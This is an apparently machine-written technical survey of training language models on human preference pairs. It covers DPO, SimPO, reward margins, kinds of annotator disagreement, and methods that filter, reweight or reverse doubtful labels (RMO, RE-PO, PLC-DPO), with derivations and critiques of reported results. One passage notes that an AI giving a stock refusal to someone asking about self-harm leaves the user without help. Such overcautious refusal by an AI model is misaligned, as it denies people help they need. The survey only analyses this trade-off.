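# Reward margins, priorities and consensus in training language models on human preferences

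## Preference pairs, reward margins and three kinds of disagreement

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and its developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of this later training uses comparisons. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt with two possible responses and chooses the better one, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. A model that does the same job as an annotator is called a judge model. The prompt, together with the preferred and rejected responses, is called a preference pair.

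One such pair answers the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first response gives a numbered list of factors to consider in 356 words. The second takes 53 words and bases the choice on the wearer's taste. The annotators did not agree on which was better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why annotators disagree, classifies the example under verbosity, meaning that people want different amounts of detail.

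The pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. Two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judge each comparison, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is. Each annotator gives an overall preference, says whether it is clear or slight, and separately compares the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

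Before training, developers commonly reduce the four answers to one by majority vote. If three of the four annotators chose the short necklace answer, the pair enters training as a win for that answer, just as it would if all four had chosen it. In its experiments, *ResponseRank* instead draws one of the four annotators' answers at random for each training pair, to imitate ordinary data collection, and leaves out ties.

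### From choices to rewards

Turning a win into a change in a model requires some link between choices and scores. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to infer the strength of sports teams from their results. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends on the two rewards in this way:

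$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. The reward margin is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

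One can also use the model to infer rewards from choices. If three annotators in four prefer the short necklace answer, the margin that best fits their choices is log 3, or about 1.1. If all four prefer it, no finite margin fits best, because a larger margin always makes four wins out of four more probable. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) draws on earlier work by Azar and colleagues to explain that unanimous labels in a finite dataset push the learned margin up without limit and make the model overconfident. A majority vote creates the same situation even when annotators disagree, since it turns three wins out of four into one win out of one.

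### Direct Preference Optimisation

The older way of using preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses earn high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that does not need a separate reward model. Most later methods start from DPO, and its derivation is short enough to follow in full.

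The model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$. A frozen copy of it from before preference training is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

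Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model and tilts it towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

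In practice nobody can compute $\pi^*$ from this formula, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. When one subtracts the reward of the rejected response $y_l$ from that of the preferred response $y_w$, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. Now put the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$. Write $\rho_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of the preferred response, and $\rho_l$ for the same quantity computed on the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is then

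$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \rho_w - \beta \rho_l\right)$$

The expression inside the brackets is DPO's reward margin. A response has a high reward if the policy gives it more probability than the reference model does. At the start of training the two models are usually the same, so every pair has a margin of zero.

Two invented examples for the necklace pair show that the margin can be the same whether the policy becomes more or less likely to give the preferred answer. In both, $\beta = 0.1$ and the annotators preferred the short answer. In the first, training raises the short answer's log-probability from −60 to −50 and lowers the long answer's from −400 to −410. The log-ratios are +10 and −10, so the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2. In the second, training lowers both log-probabilities, the short answer's from −60 to −70 and the long answer's from −400 to −430. The log-ratios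 are −10 and −30, so the margin is again 2.

### SimPO and the target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object to the reference model because it takes up memory and computing time, and because the trained model generates text without it. DPO's reward depends on a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, so DPO can assign the preferred response the higher reward while the trained model still gives the rejected one a higher probability. Among the training pairs that their DPO model ordered correctly by reward, nearly half were in the wrong order by average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word).

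Their variant uses that average as the reward. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, the reward is $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\beta$ now only sets the scale, and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - g\right)$$

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Suppose the two necklace answers are equally fluent, averaging −1 per word. Their totals are −356 and −53. If the long answer is preferred, its total starts 303 lower, and training on totals has to raise the probability of long text in general to close the gap. Dividing by length removes this gap. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, the trained model produced long, repetitive text, and its average log-probability was strongly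 correlated with length. The rank correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for full SimPO and 0.59 for DPO.

The constant $g$ at the end of the loss is the target margin. It requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the rejected response's by more than $g$, rather than by more than zero, before the pair counts as learned. Statisticians call the same term in Bradley–Terry models home advantage, and here the rejected response has the advantage. With $g = 1$ and equal rewards, the formula gives the preferred response only a 27% chance of winning. Meng and colleagues found that values of $g$ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well, with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5.

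How much the target margin adds depends on the model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a baseline's on 805 questions, and the win rates given here are corrected for length. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. Starting from a Mistral 7B base model, SimPO reached 21.5%. Setting the target margin to zero lowered this to 16.8%, while removing the length division lowered it to 11.9%. Starting from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the figures were 32.1%, 30.9% and 19.1%. For the instruction-tuned model, the loss from dropping the target margin is about the size of the measurement's spread (the paper gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points for the uncorrected win rate). The length division clearly matters in both cases.

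As the target margin increased further, the model ranked more and more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell.

### How the margin sets the size of the update

The DPO and SimPO losses have the same form, $-\log \sigma(m - g)$, where $m$ is the reward margin of a pair and $g$ is the target margin, which is zero in DPO. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(g - m)$. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and $\sigma(g - m)$ is the pair's weight in that step.

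| Reward margin $m$ | Weight without a target margin | Weight with $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The method gives a large weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and a small weight to pairs that it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues report that this weighting is needed in practice, because a version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate.

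The target margin raises every weight, but by a larger factor as $m$ grows. At $m = 0$ the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73, a factor of about 1.5. At $m = 2$ it more than doubles, from 0.12 to 0.27, and for very large margins the factor approaches $e$, about 2.7. The proportional increase is therefore largest for pairs the model already ranks correctly. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) call this overfitting and regard it as a flaw of any fixed target margin.

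They also show that DPO has a hidden target margin. If only the policy's log-probabilities count as reward, the reference model's term acts as a target, $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, which differs from pair to pair. Where the reference model already favoured the preferred response, the policy has to favour it by more than the reference model did. Where the reference model favoured the rejected response, the target is negative, and the weight can become small while the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. This explains the mismatch that Meng and colleagues measured, since DPO rewards a change from the reference model regardless of how that model ranked the pair.

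The weights in the table shrink but never reach zero, so the loss always falls a little when the margin grows. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, make this exact. They treat many methods as attempts to match some desired gap in reward, and in their scheme the gap that DPO tries to match is infinite. A label that says only which response is better gives the training a direction and no distance. Information about distance has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a separate reward model that scores both responses. Such a model has its own margin for each pair, which Rho calls explicit, as against the implicit margin computed from the policy. The explicit margin stays fixed during training, while the implicit one changes at every step. The two can also conflict: measures of data quality that rely on one margin alone often rate the same pair in contradictory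 ways, according to Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*

The necklace pair is recorded as a win for the short answer. The policy's margin on the pair determines a weight, and the update moves the two answers apart. The fourth annotator preferred the long answer, but that vote does not appear in $\sigma(g - m)$.

### Three meanings of disagreement

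Whether the loss of that vote matters depends on why the fourth annotator voted that way. There are three kinds of disagreement, and each should be handled differently.

The disagreement may come from a mistake. One prompt in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several annotators for each pair, asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo $n$, and one of the responses offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. An annotator who prefers that response because it looks competent has missed the error, and would probably change the label if a colleague pointed it out. Even this disagreement may not be a mistake, because Zhang and colleagues note that annotators may also see the same error and differ on how much it matters.

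Another kind of disagreement is a difference between annotators who have each judged carefully and would stand by their labels. The necklace pair is one example. Another is a pair of responses to the request "pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes the database program in the first person and the other displays its command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues use the term "diverging preferences" for pairs on which annotators favour different responses, excluding those with only ties or slight preferences. The term describes how annotators voted, so these pairs can still include slips.

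A conflict between objectives can arise with only one annotator. An objective is a single quality on which someone scores responses, such as harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness, and one response can be better than another on one objective but worse on a second. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what to do about thoughts of self-harm, where a stock refusal is harmless but leaves the user without help. An annotator who compares the refusal with a fuller but riskier answer may be quite sure which is safer and which is more useful, but must still decide whether safety or usefulness should count for more.

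These situations overlap. A MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one response says that there are none, and the other lists some. Annotators could all agree that the first is safer and the second does more of what the user asked, but still prefer different responses because they weigh the two qualities differently. Unlike a single overall label, MultiPref's separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness can help to distinguish this from cases where people disagree about what is helpful.

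Collecting more labels helps correct annotators' mistakes. If a right answer exists and each annotator independently misses it one time in five, a majority of three finds it about 90% of the time, and larger groups do better still. If 60% of people really prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, more labels only make it more certain that the majority vote will favor short answers, and the result will not reflect the other 40%. Collecting more labels for harmlessness and helpfulness also can't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

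### Three meanings of consensus

The word "consensus" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the human annotators who compared two responses chose the same one, or that several judge models did. Papers do not always distinguish the two. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) counts both human labellers and distinct reward models as annotators, and one of its four datasets, PersonalLLM, contains scores from reward models but no human judgements. Agreement between models is weaker evidence about what people want, since two models trained on the same majority votes may agree for that reason alone.

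Consensus between objectives means that one response, or one rule for choosing responses, meets several objectives at once. The full title of *SPA* uses "consensus" in this sense, although the method ranks the objectives, placing harmlessness or honesty before helpfulness. The policy scores its own responses on both objectives, so the method involves no agreement between people.

Two questions remain. The first is how a trained model changes when developers reshape its reward margins. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026), for example, adds a term to the loss that encourages larger margins. A larger margin might reflect a better grasp of what people prefer, or only more confidence in the same labels. The second question is whether disagreement can be resolved into one consistent training target, since a labeling mistake, a difference in taste and a conflict between safety and helpfulness can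 all enter the loss as the same single label.

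## The case for widening margins and removing doubtful pairs

DPO gives its largest weights to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order from their labels. The model has the most to learn from these pairs if the labels are right, but if the labels are wrong, its largest updates come from mislabeled data. RMO treats many of these pairs as mislabeled. It removes pairs with doubtful margins, spreads the rest evenly over the training batches, and adds a loss term that widens margins.

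### Low margins as a sign of bad labels

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Anthropic HH, a public dataset in which people compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled it only about 63% of the time. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different random order, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

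They then asked GPT-4 to label held-out pairs. It agreed with the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. In one high-margin pair, one response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other offers an address. In a pair with a margin of almost exactly zero, both responses ask nearly the same question about what kind of running the user has in mind.

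The low-margin labels also harmed training. Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by margin, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths improved accuracy. Reversing purely random labels would not have done so, so many of these labels seem to be wrong. However, GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set, so both results depend on its judgments of what people prefer.

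Later work supports the same conclusion. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label to which a reward model gave a negative margin, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH and 20% in a summarisation dataset. DPO improved more on the altered labels than on the originals. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of public preference datasets, found that low-margin and inconsistent pairs were common and harmful, and that removing them improved results across several models and benchmarks.

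There is reason to expect labeling errors to shrink margins. If a share $\eta$ of careful annotators prefers the first response, the average DPO loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of $\log \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that errors replace $\eta$ in this formula with $q$, the share of recorded labels that favor the first response. If 90% of careful annotators prefer the first response, the margin is 2.2. If one label in five then flips at random, $q$ is 74% and the margin falls to 1.05.

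Inferring the cause from the margin is harder. A pair on which careful people really do split 74 to 26 ends up with the same margin of 1.05, so we can't distinguish the two cases by the margin alone.

### Filtering with a proxy model

Ru and colleagues begin by training a proxy model on all the pairs, only to see what happens to the margins. For each pair they compare the proxy's margin with that of the base model. DPO's own margin is zero for every pair before training, so it can't serve for this comparison. The margin that the paper defines for its batches is the plain difference in log-probability,

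$$d = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

and the filter presumably uses it too.

The first filter removes a pair if its margin is negative under the base model and even lower under the proxy. Training on a pair raises its own margin, so if the margin falls, the other pairs must have lowered it by more. This is reasonable evidence that the label conflicts with the rest of the data, but it doesn't show whether the annotator made a mistake or has a preference that most annotators don't share.

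Response length affects $d$ because $d$ compares totals over whole responses. The two necklace answers differ by 303 in log-probability, so the margin is strongly positive if annotators prefer the short one and strongly negative if they prefer the long one. When lengths differ this much, the sign of $d$ depends mostly on whether the preferred response is the shorter or the longer one. The first filter can only remove pairs with a negative margin, so it will tend to remove those in which people preferred the longer response.

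The second filter thins out pairs whose margins stay small after training. The paper prints the probability of keeping a pair as

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{|d_{\text{proxy}}| - \tau}{\gamma}\right)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\gamma$, set to 1, controls how sharp it is. With $\tau = 14$, the value used in the main experiments, a pair with a margin of zero gets a probability of nearly 1 and a pair with a margin of 30 gets nearly 0. As printed, then, the formula keeps the small margins and discards the large ones, which is the opposite of what the text describes. It makes sense if $P$ is the probability of removal.

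The paper's other numbers support that reading. The variance of $d$ within randomly drawn batches is about 20,000, so a typical margin is around 140 in size and few pairs lie within 14 of zero. Removing those pairs is consistent with the 6% of data the paper reports filtering out, whereas keeping only those pairs would discard most of the dataset. The released code would show which version Ru and colleagues ran.

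### Batches with varied margins

A model trains on a small batch of pairs at a time, and RMO arranges the batches so that each contains a wide range of margins. It sorts all the pairs by $d$ and assigns them to the $n$ batches in turn, so the first batch receives pairs 1, $n+1$, $2n+1$ and so on. It then repeatedly picks two pairs at random from different batches and swaps them if this raises the sum of the variances within batches. It stops when the improvement over a set number of accepted swaps falls below a threshold such as 0.1%.

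The effect of this is narrower than it sounds. For $n$ batches of equal size, the law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \operatorname{Var}_j(d) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\bar d_j - \bar d\right)^2$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_j(d)$ is the variance within batch $j$, $\bar d_j$ is the batch's average margin and $\bar d$ is the average over all pairs. Rearranging pairs cannot change the left-hand side. The first term on the right can therefore grow only if the second shrinks, and maximising variance within batches is the same as making the batch averages equal. No pair's margin changes, and no pair enters or leaves the data.

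Random batches already have close to the greatest possible variance. A random batch of $m$ pairs has, on average, a share $(m-1)/m$ of it, so perfectly balancing batches of 15 would add about 7%. Ru and colleagues report increases of 7.0% to 8.1% over random batches on their four models. They also built batches with as little variance as possible, which lowered it from about 20,000 to about 500, but nobody would train on such batches by accident.

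Balancing might still help. A batch of pairs where people preferred the longer response pushes the model towards length, and a later batch may push it back. If $d$ largely tracks the difference in length, batches with equal average $d$ would even out these swings.

### The auxiliary loss

The last part of RMO adds a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \lambda\, \sigma\left(\frac{\tilde d - d}{\alpha}\right)$$

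Here $\tilde d$ is the median margin under the proxy model, which is a fixed number. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. The term is close to $\lambda$ for a margin far below the median and close to zero for one far above it. Ru and colleagues describe it as a penalty on pairs whose margins fall below the median.

Training follows the slope of the loss, though, and not its height. The derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so with $u = (\tilde d - d)/\alpha$,

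$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}}{\partial d} = -\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\, \sigma(u)\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big)$$

The product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ reaches its maximum of 1/4 at $u = 0$, where the pair's margin equals the median. The push towards a wider margin is therefore strongest for pairs at the median and weakens equally on both sides. A pair $2\alpha$ above or below the median gets 42% of the maximum push, and a pair $4\alpha$ away gets 7%.

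The auxiliary loss has little effect on pairs whose margins are far below the median, which makes sense if their labels are wrong. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair more weight as its margin becomes more negative.

The paper sets $\alpha$ to 125 for DPO. Its plot of margins after training runs from about −20 to 30. Across that range, the term's reward for each unit of extra margin stays within 2% of its maximum, so it is almost equal for every pair.

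The auxiliary loss matters most for pairs the model has already learned. With $\lambda = 2$, its push is about 0.004 per unit of $d$. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's push falls from 0.05 at a reward margin of zero to 0.012 at a margin of 2 and 0.002 at a margin of 4. Above a margin of about 3, the auxiliary loss has the larger push.

### What RMO gained

The main experiments use 10,000 dialogues from Anthropic HH, a fifth for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. They train instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion. GPT-4o compares each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 questions with those of the model it started from. A score of 50% therefore means that training made no difference, and the scores cannot be compared with SimPO's, which were measured against GPT-4 Turbo.

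The length-controlled win rates, in per cent, are as follows.

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random batches | 54.00 | 50.00 | 57.09 | 55.80 |
| DPO, varied batches | 56.39 | 53.81 | 59.20 | 59.72 |
| Varied batches and filter | 56.43 | 54.58 | 60.78 | 60.79 |
| Varied batches and auxiliary loss | 57.25 | 54.02 | 62.34 | 59.80 |
| All three (RMO) | 59.78 | 55.72 | 62.36 | 61.31 |

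RMO comes out ahead on all four models, beating ordinary DPO by an average of 5.57 points in length-controlled win rate and 4.88 points in raw win rate. The paper reports a length-controlled gain of 3.4 points and a raw gain of 5.2, which do not match its own table. These figures match the average of the length-controlled and raw gains over ordinary DPO, which is 3.4 points for the filter and the auxiliary loss with random batches, and 5.2 points for full RMO.

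The gains reported for each part need a similar correction. Ru and colleagues credit the filter with 3.52 points and the auxiliary loss with 3.78 when each is added to varied batches, but these are gains over DPO with random batches, so each includes the gain from batching. Compared with DPO with varied batches, the filter adds 0.9 points of length-controlled win rate on average and the auxiliary loss adds 1.1. With random batches, the filter adds 2.8 and the auxiliary loss 1.6. Rearranging the batches, the only step that changes neither the data nor the loss, gives the largest single gain, 3.1 points.

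The error bars are about ±1.75 points for raw win rates and between ±0.1 and ±0.5 for length-controlled ones. The larger figure reflects only the number of questions, since a proportion near one half measured on 805 questions has a standard error of 1.76 points, so it leaves out variation between training runs. A total gain of nearly 5 points that recurs on four models is unlikely to be luck, but differences of about a point between versions could easily be due to chance, so the experiments provide little evidence about which part of RMO matters.

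RMO also improved SimPO on the 3B Llama model, raising the length-controlled win rate from 60.00% to 63.76% on Anthropic HH and from 65.91% to 69.52% on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by AI models. The auxiliary loss accounted for a little over 1 point of each gain.

Removing more pairs or widening the margins raised win rates only up to a point. On the 1B Llama model, the length-controlled win rate peaked when the filter removed 10% of the pairs and then declined. Ru and colleagues attributed the decline to the loss of informative pairs. Raising $\lambda$ kept widening the margins and improving the model's accuracy at ranking pairs, but win rates peaked at $\lambda = 2$. Meng and colleagues saw the same pattern with SimPO's target margin.

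### The appeal to reward variance

Ru and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for wider margins, taken from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies RLHF with a separate reward model. The paper focuses on reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across responses sampled from the policy for one prompt. If the policy's likely responses all earn nearly the same reward, reinforcement learning has little signal to learn from, even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance.

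They tested this with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, using one strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They compressed its rewards without changing the ranking, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low reward variance. Training against it raised the true reward more slowly than training against reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. Accuracy also mattered, because the true reward levelled off sooner, and could fall, with longer training against the imperfect models.

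This result leads almost directly to RMO. If a policy produces only the two responses in a preference pair, each half the time, the average reward is midway between their two rewards, and each reward differs from the average by half the margin. The variance is then a quarter of the squared margin, so a wider margin means more variance.

The algebra is right, but the setting differs from the theorem's. The two responses come from a dataset, and the policy may rarely produce either of them. Razin and colleagues also analyse a fixed reward model used to train a separate policy. In DPO the reward is computed from the policy itself, so there is no later training stage that a wider margin could speed up. They leave methods like DPO to future work. They suggest larger margins as one way to train reward models with more variance, but they warn against simply inflating rewards, and in preliminary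 experiments multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change the trends. Their theorem makes RMO's auxiliary loss reasonable to try, but the evidence that it works has to come from the win rates.

### Estimating which annotators to trust

A filter either keeps a pair or drops it. Since reversing the lowest-margin labels improved Wang and colleagues' reward models, dropping those pairs discards information. Several methods instead estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. For example, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) predicts the chance of a flipped label from features of the pair, including the reward margin, and alternates between updating the predictor and the language model.

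Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of annotators. They assume that every pair has one preference free of noise, and that annotator $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$. Let $p$ be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded label. For DPO this is $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. The label could have come about because it is right and the annotator reported it correctly, or because the opposite is right and the annotator got it wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

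$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

The method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first computes $w$ for each label from the current model and reliabilities. Then it trains the model on each label both as recorded, with weight $w$, and reversed, with weight $1-w$, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels. In practice, it does this batch by batch and moves each reliability only part of the way towards that average.

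The slope of the mixed loss with respect to $m$ works out as $p - w$, so the push towards the recorded label is $w - p$. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, this gives:

| Reward margin $m$ | Push in DPO | Confidence $w$ | Push in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

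DPO pushes hardest on the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, while RE-PO barely pushes on them. Cao and colleagues write that training on a noisy label reverses direction as $w$ approaches zero. The slope shows that this happens only for annotators who are wrong more than half the time. If $\eta_k$ is above one half, $w$ is always larger than $p$, so training still pushes toward the recorded label, even if only weakly.

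MultiPref identifies its annotators, so Cao and colleagues could estimate a separate reliability for each of 227 people. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 36.7% to 41.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A second judge model also favoured RE-PO. Most of the estimated reliabilities ended up close to 1. A tail of clearly lower ones remained whether the starting value was 0.80 or 0.99.

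Those low values show that some people's labels regularly conflict with what the model has learned from everyone else. Either carelessness or an unusual but consistent taste would cause this. Cao and colleagues checked that the method recovers known reliabilities, but they created the unreliable annotators by adding noise to copies of a dataset, so the test included nobody with a different taste.

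The method's largest reported gain is on data without annotator identities, where Cao and colleagues treat all labels as the work of one person. The length-controlled win rate of the Mistral model rose from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%. The size of the gain depends heavily on settings. With other starting reliabilities or update speeds, the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%, still above DPO's. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, later ran RE-PO as a baseline. RE-PO won more than half of its comparisons against DPO on six of seven test sets with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fewer than half on six of seven with a 7-billion-parameter one.

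### Reversing a single label

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair, rather than each annotator, a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1. The likelihood of the recorded label becomes $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $w = 1/2$ the likelihood is 1/2 for any $p$, so the pair has no effect on training. At $w = 0$ the method trains on the reversed label.

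With a free weight for every pair, the method could explain away any label it found inconvenient. Luo and colleagues therefore charge a penalty for lowering a weight. The penalty rises as the weight starts to fall, then levels off, so a complete reversal has a finite cost. Every weight starts at 1 and stays there as long as the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. For a label that the model finds less likely than not, the update is

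$$w_{\text{new}} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{k}{1+k}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-2p}\right\}$$

where $k$ is the current slope of the penalty, which shrinks as the weight falls. To calculate $p$ here, the method first divides all margins by their typical spread. Otherwise it would flag more and more pairs as margins grew during training.

Suppose the method tolerates contradictions of up to one unit of spread, and the penalty levels off at a weight of 0.5. If a pair's margin stays at −2 units, its weight falls from 1 to 0.73, 0.56, 0.26 and finally 0. After the fourth update, the model trains on the opposite label.

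Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose we know that a pair's true margin is $d^*$ and must judge from one label whether its annotator reports preferences correctly or reversed, with both equally likely beforehand. Even the best possible rule errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d^*|})$, which is 50% for a margin of zero, 27% for a margin of 1 and 12% for a margin of 2. A surprising label on a close pair is therefore little evidence of a mistake. This weakens the case for treating small margins as a sign of bad labels, although one can still drop such pairs because the model learns little from them.

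In their language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues deliberately flipped 10% to 30% of the labels. Their method's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the clean labels. The method is designed for random flips, so this shows that it can correct accidental labeling errors, but the experiments did not test it on labels from people who disagree.

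### Allowing for ties

Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, adds the possibility that neither response is really better. It computes a score, $z$, for how many standard deviations a pair's margin lies above or below the running average of recent margins. A high $z$ counts in favour of the recorded label, a low $z$ in favour of its reverse, and a value near zero in favour of a tie. The method turns $z$ into three weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the DPO loss, the DPO loss on the reversed label, and a loss for ties that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and gradually introduces the correction, mostly on pairs where one weight dominates.

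Subtracting the average can give a pair a negative $z$, which counts as evidence that its label is reversed, even when the model agrees with the label. Late in training, for example, the average margin might be 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a pair with a margin of 1 has a $z$ of −1.3. Luo and colleagues rescale their margins without subtracting the average, so a negative value always means that the model disagrees with the label.

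Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The results were uneven; with the smallest Qwen model, PLC-DPO won 66.9% on one set of questions and 42.5% on another. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the 7-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO won 56.75% against DPO. ROPO, an earlier method that down-weights or discards doubtful pairs but never reverses them, won 56.50%, so on that test correcting doubtful labels had almost no advantage over ignoring them.

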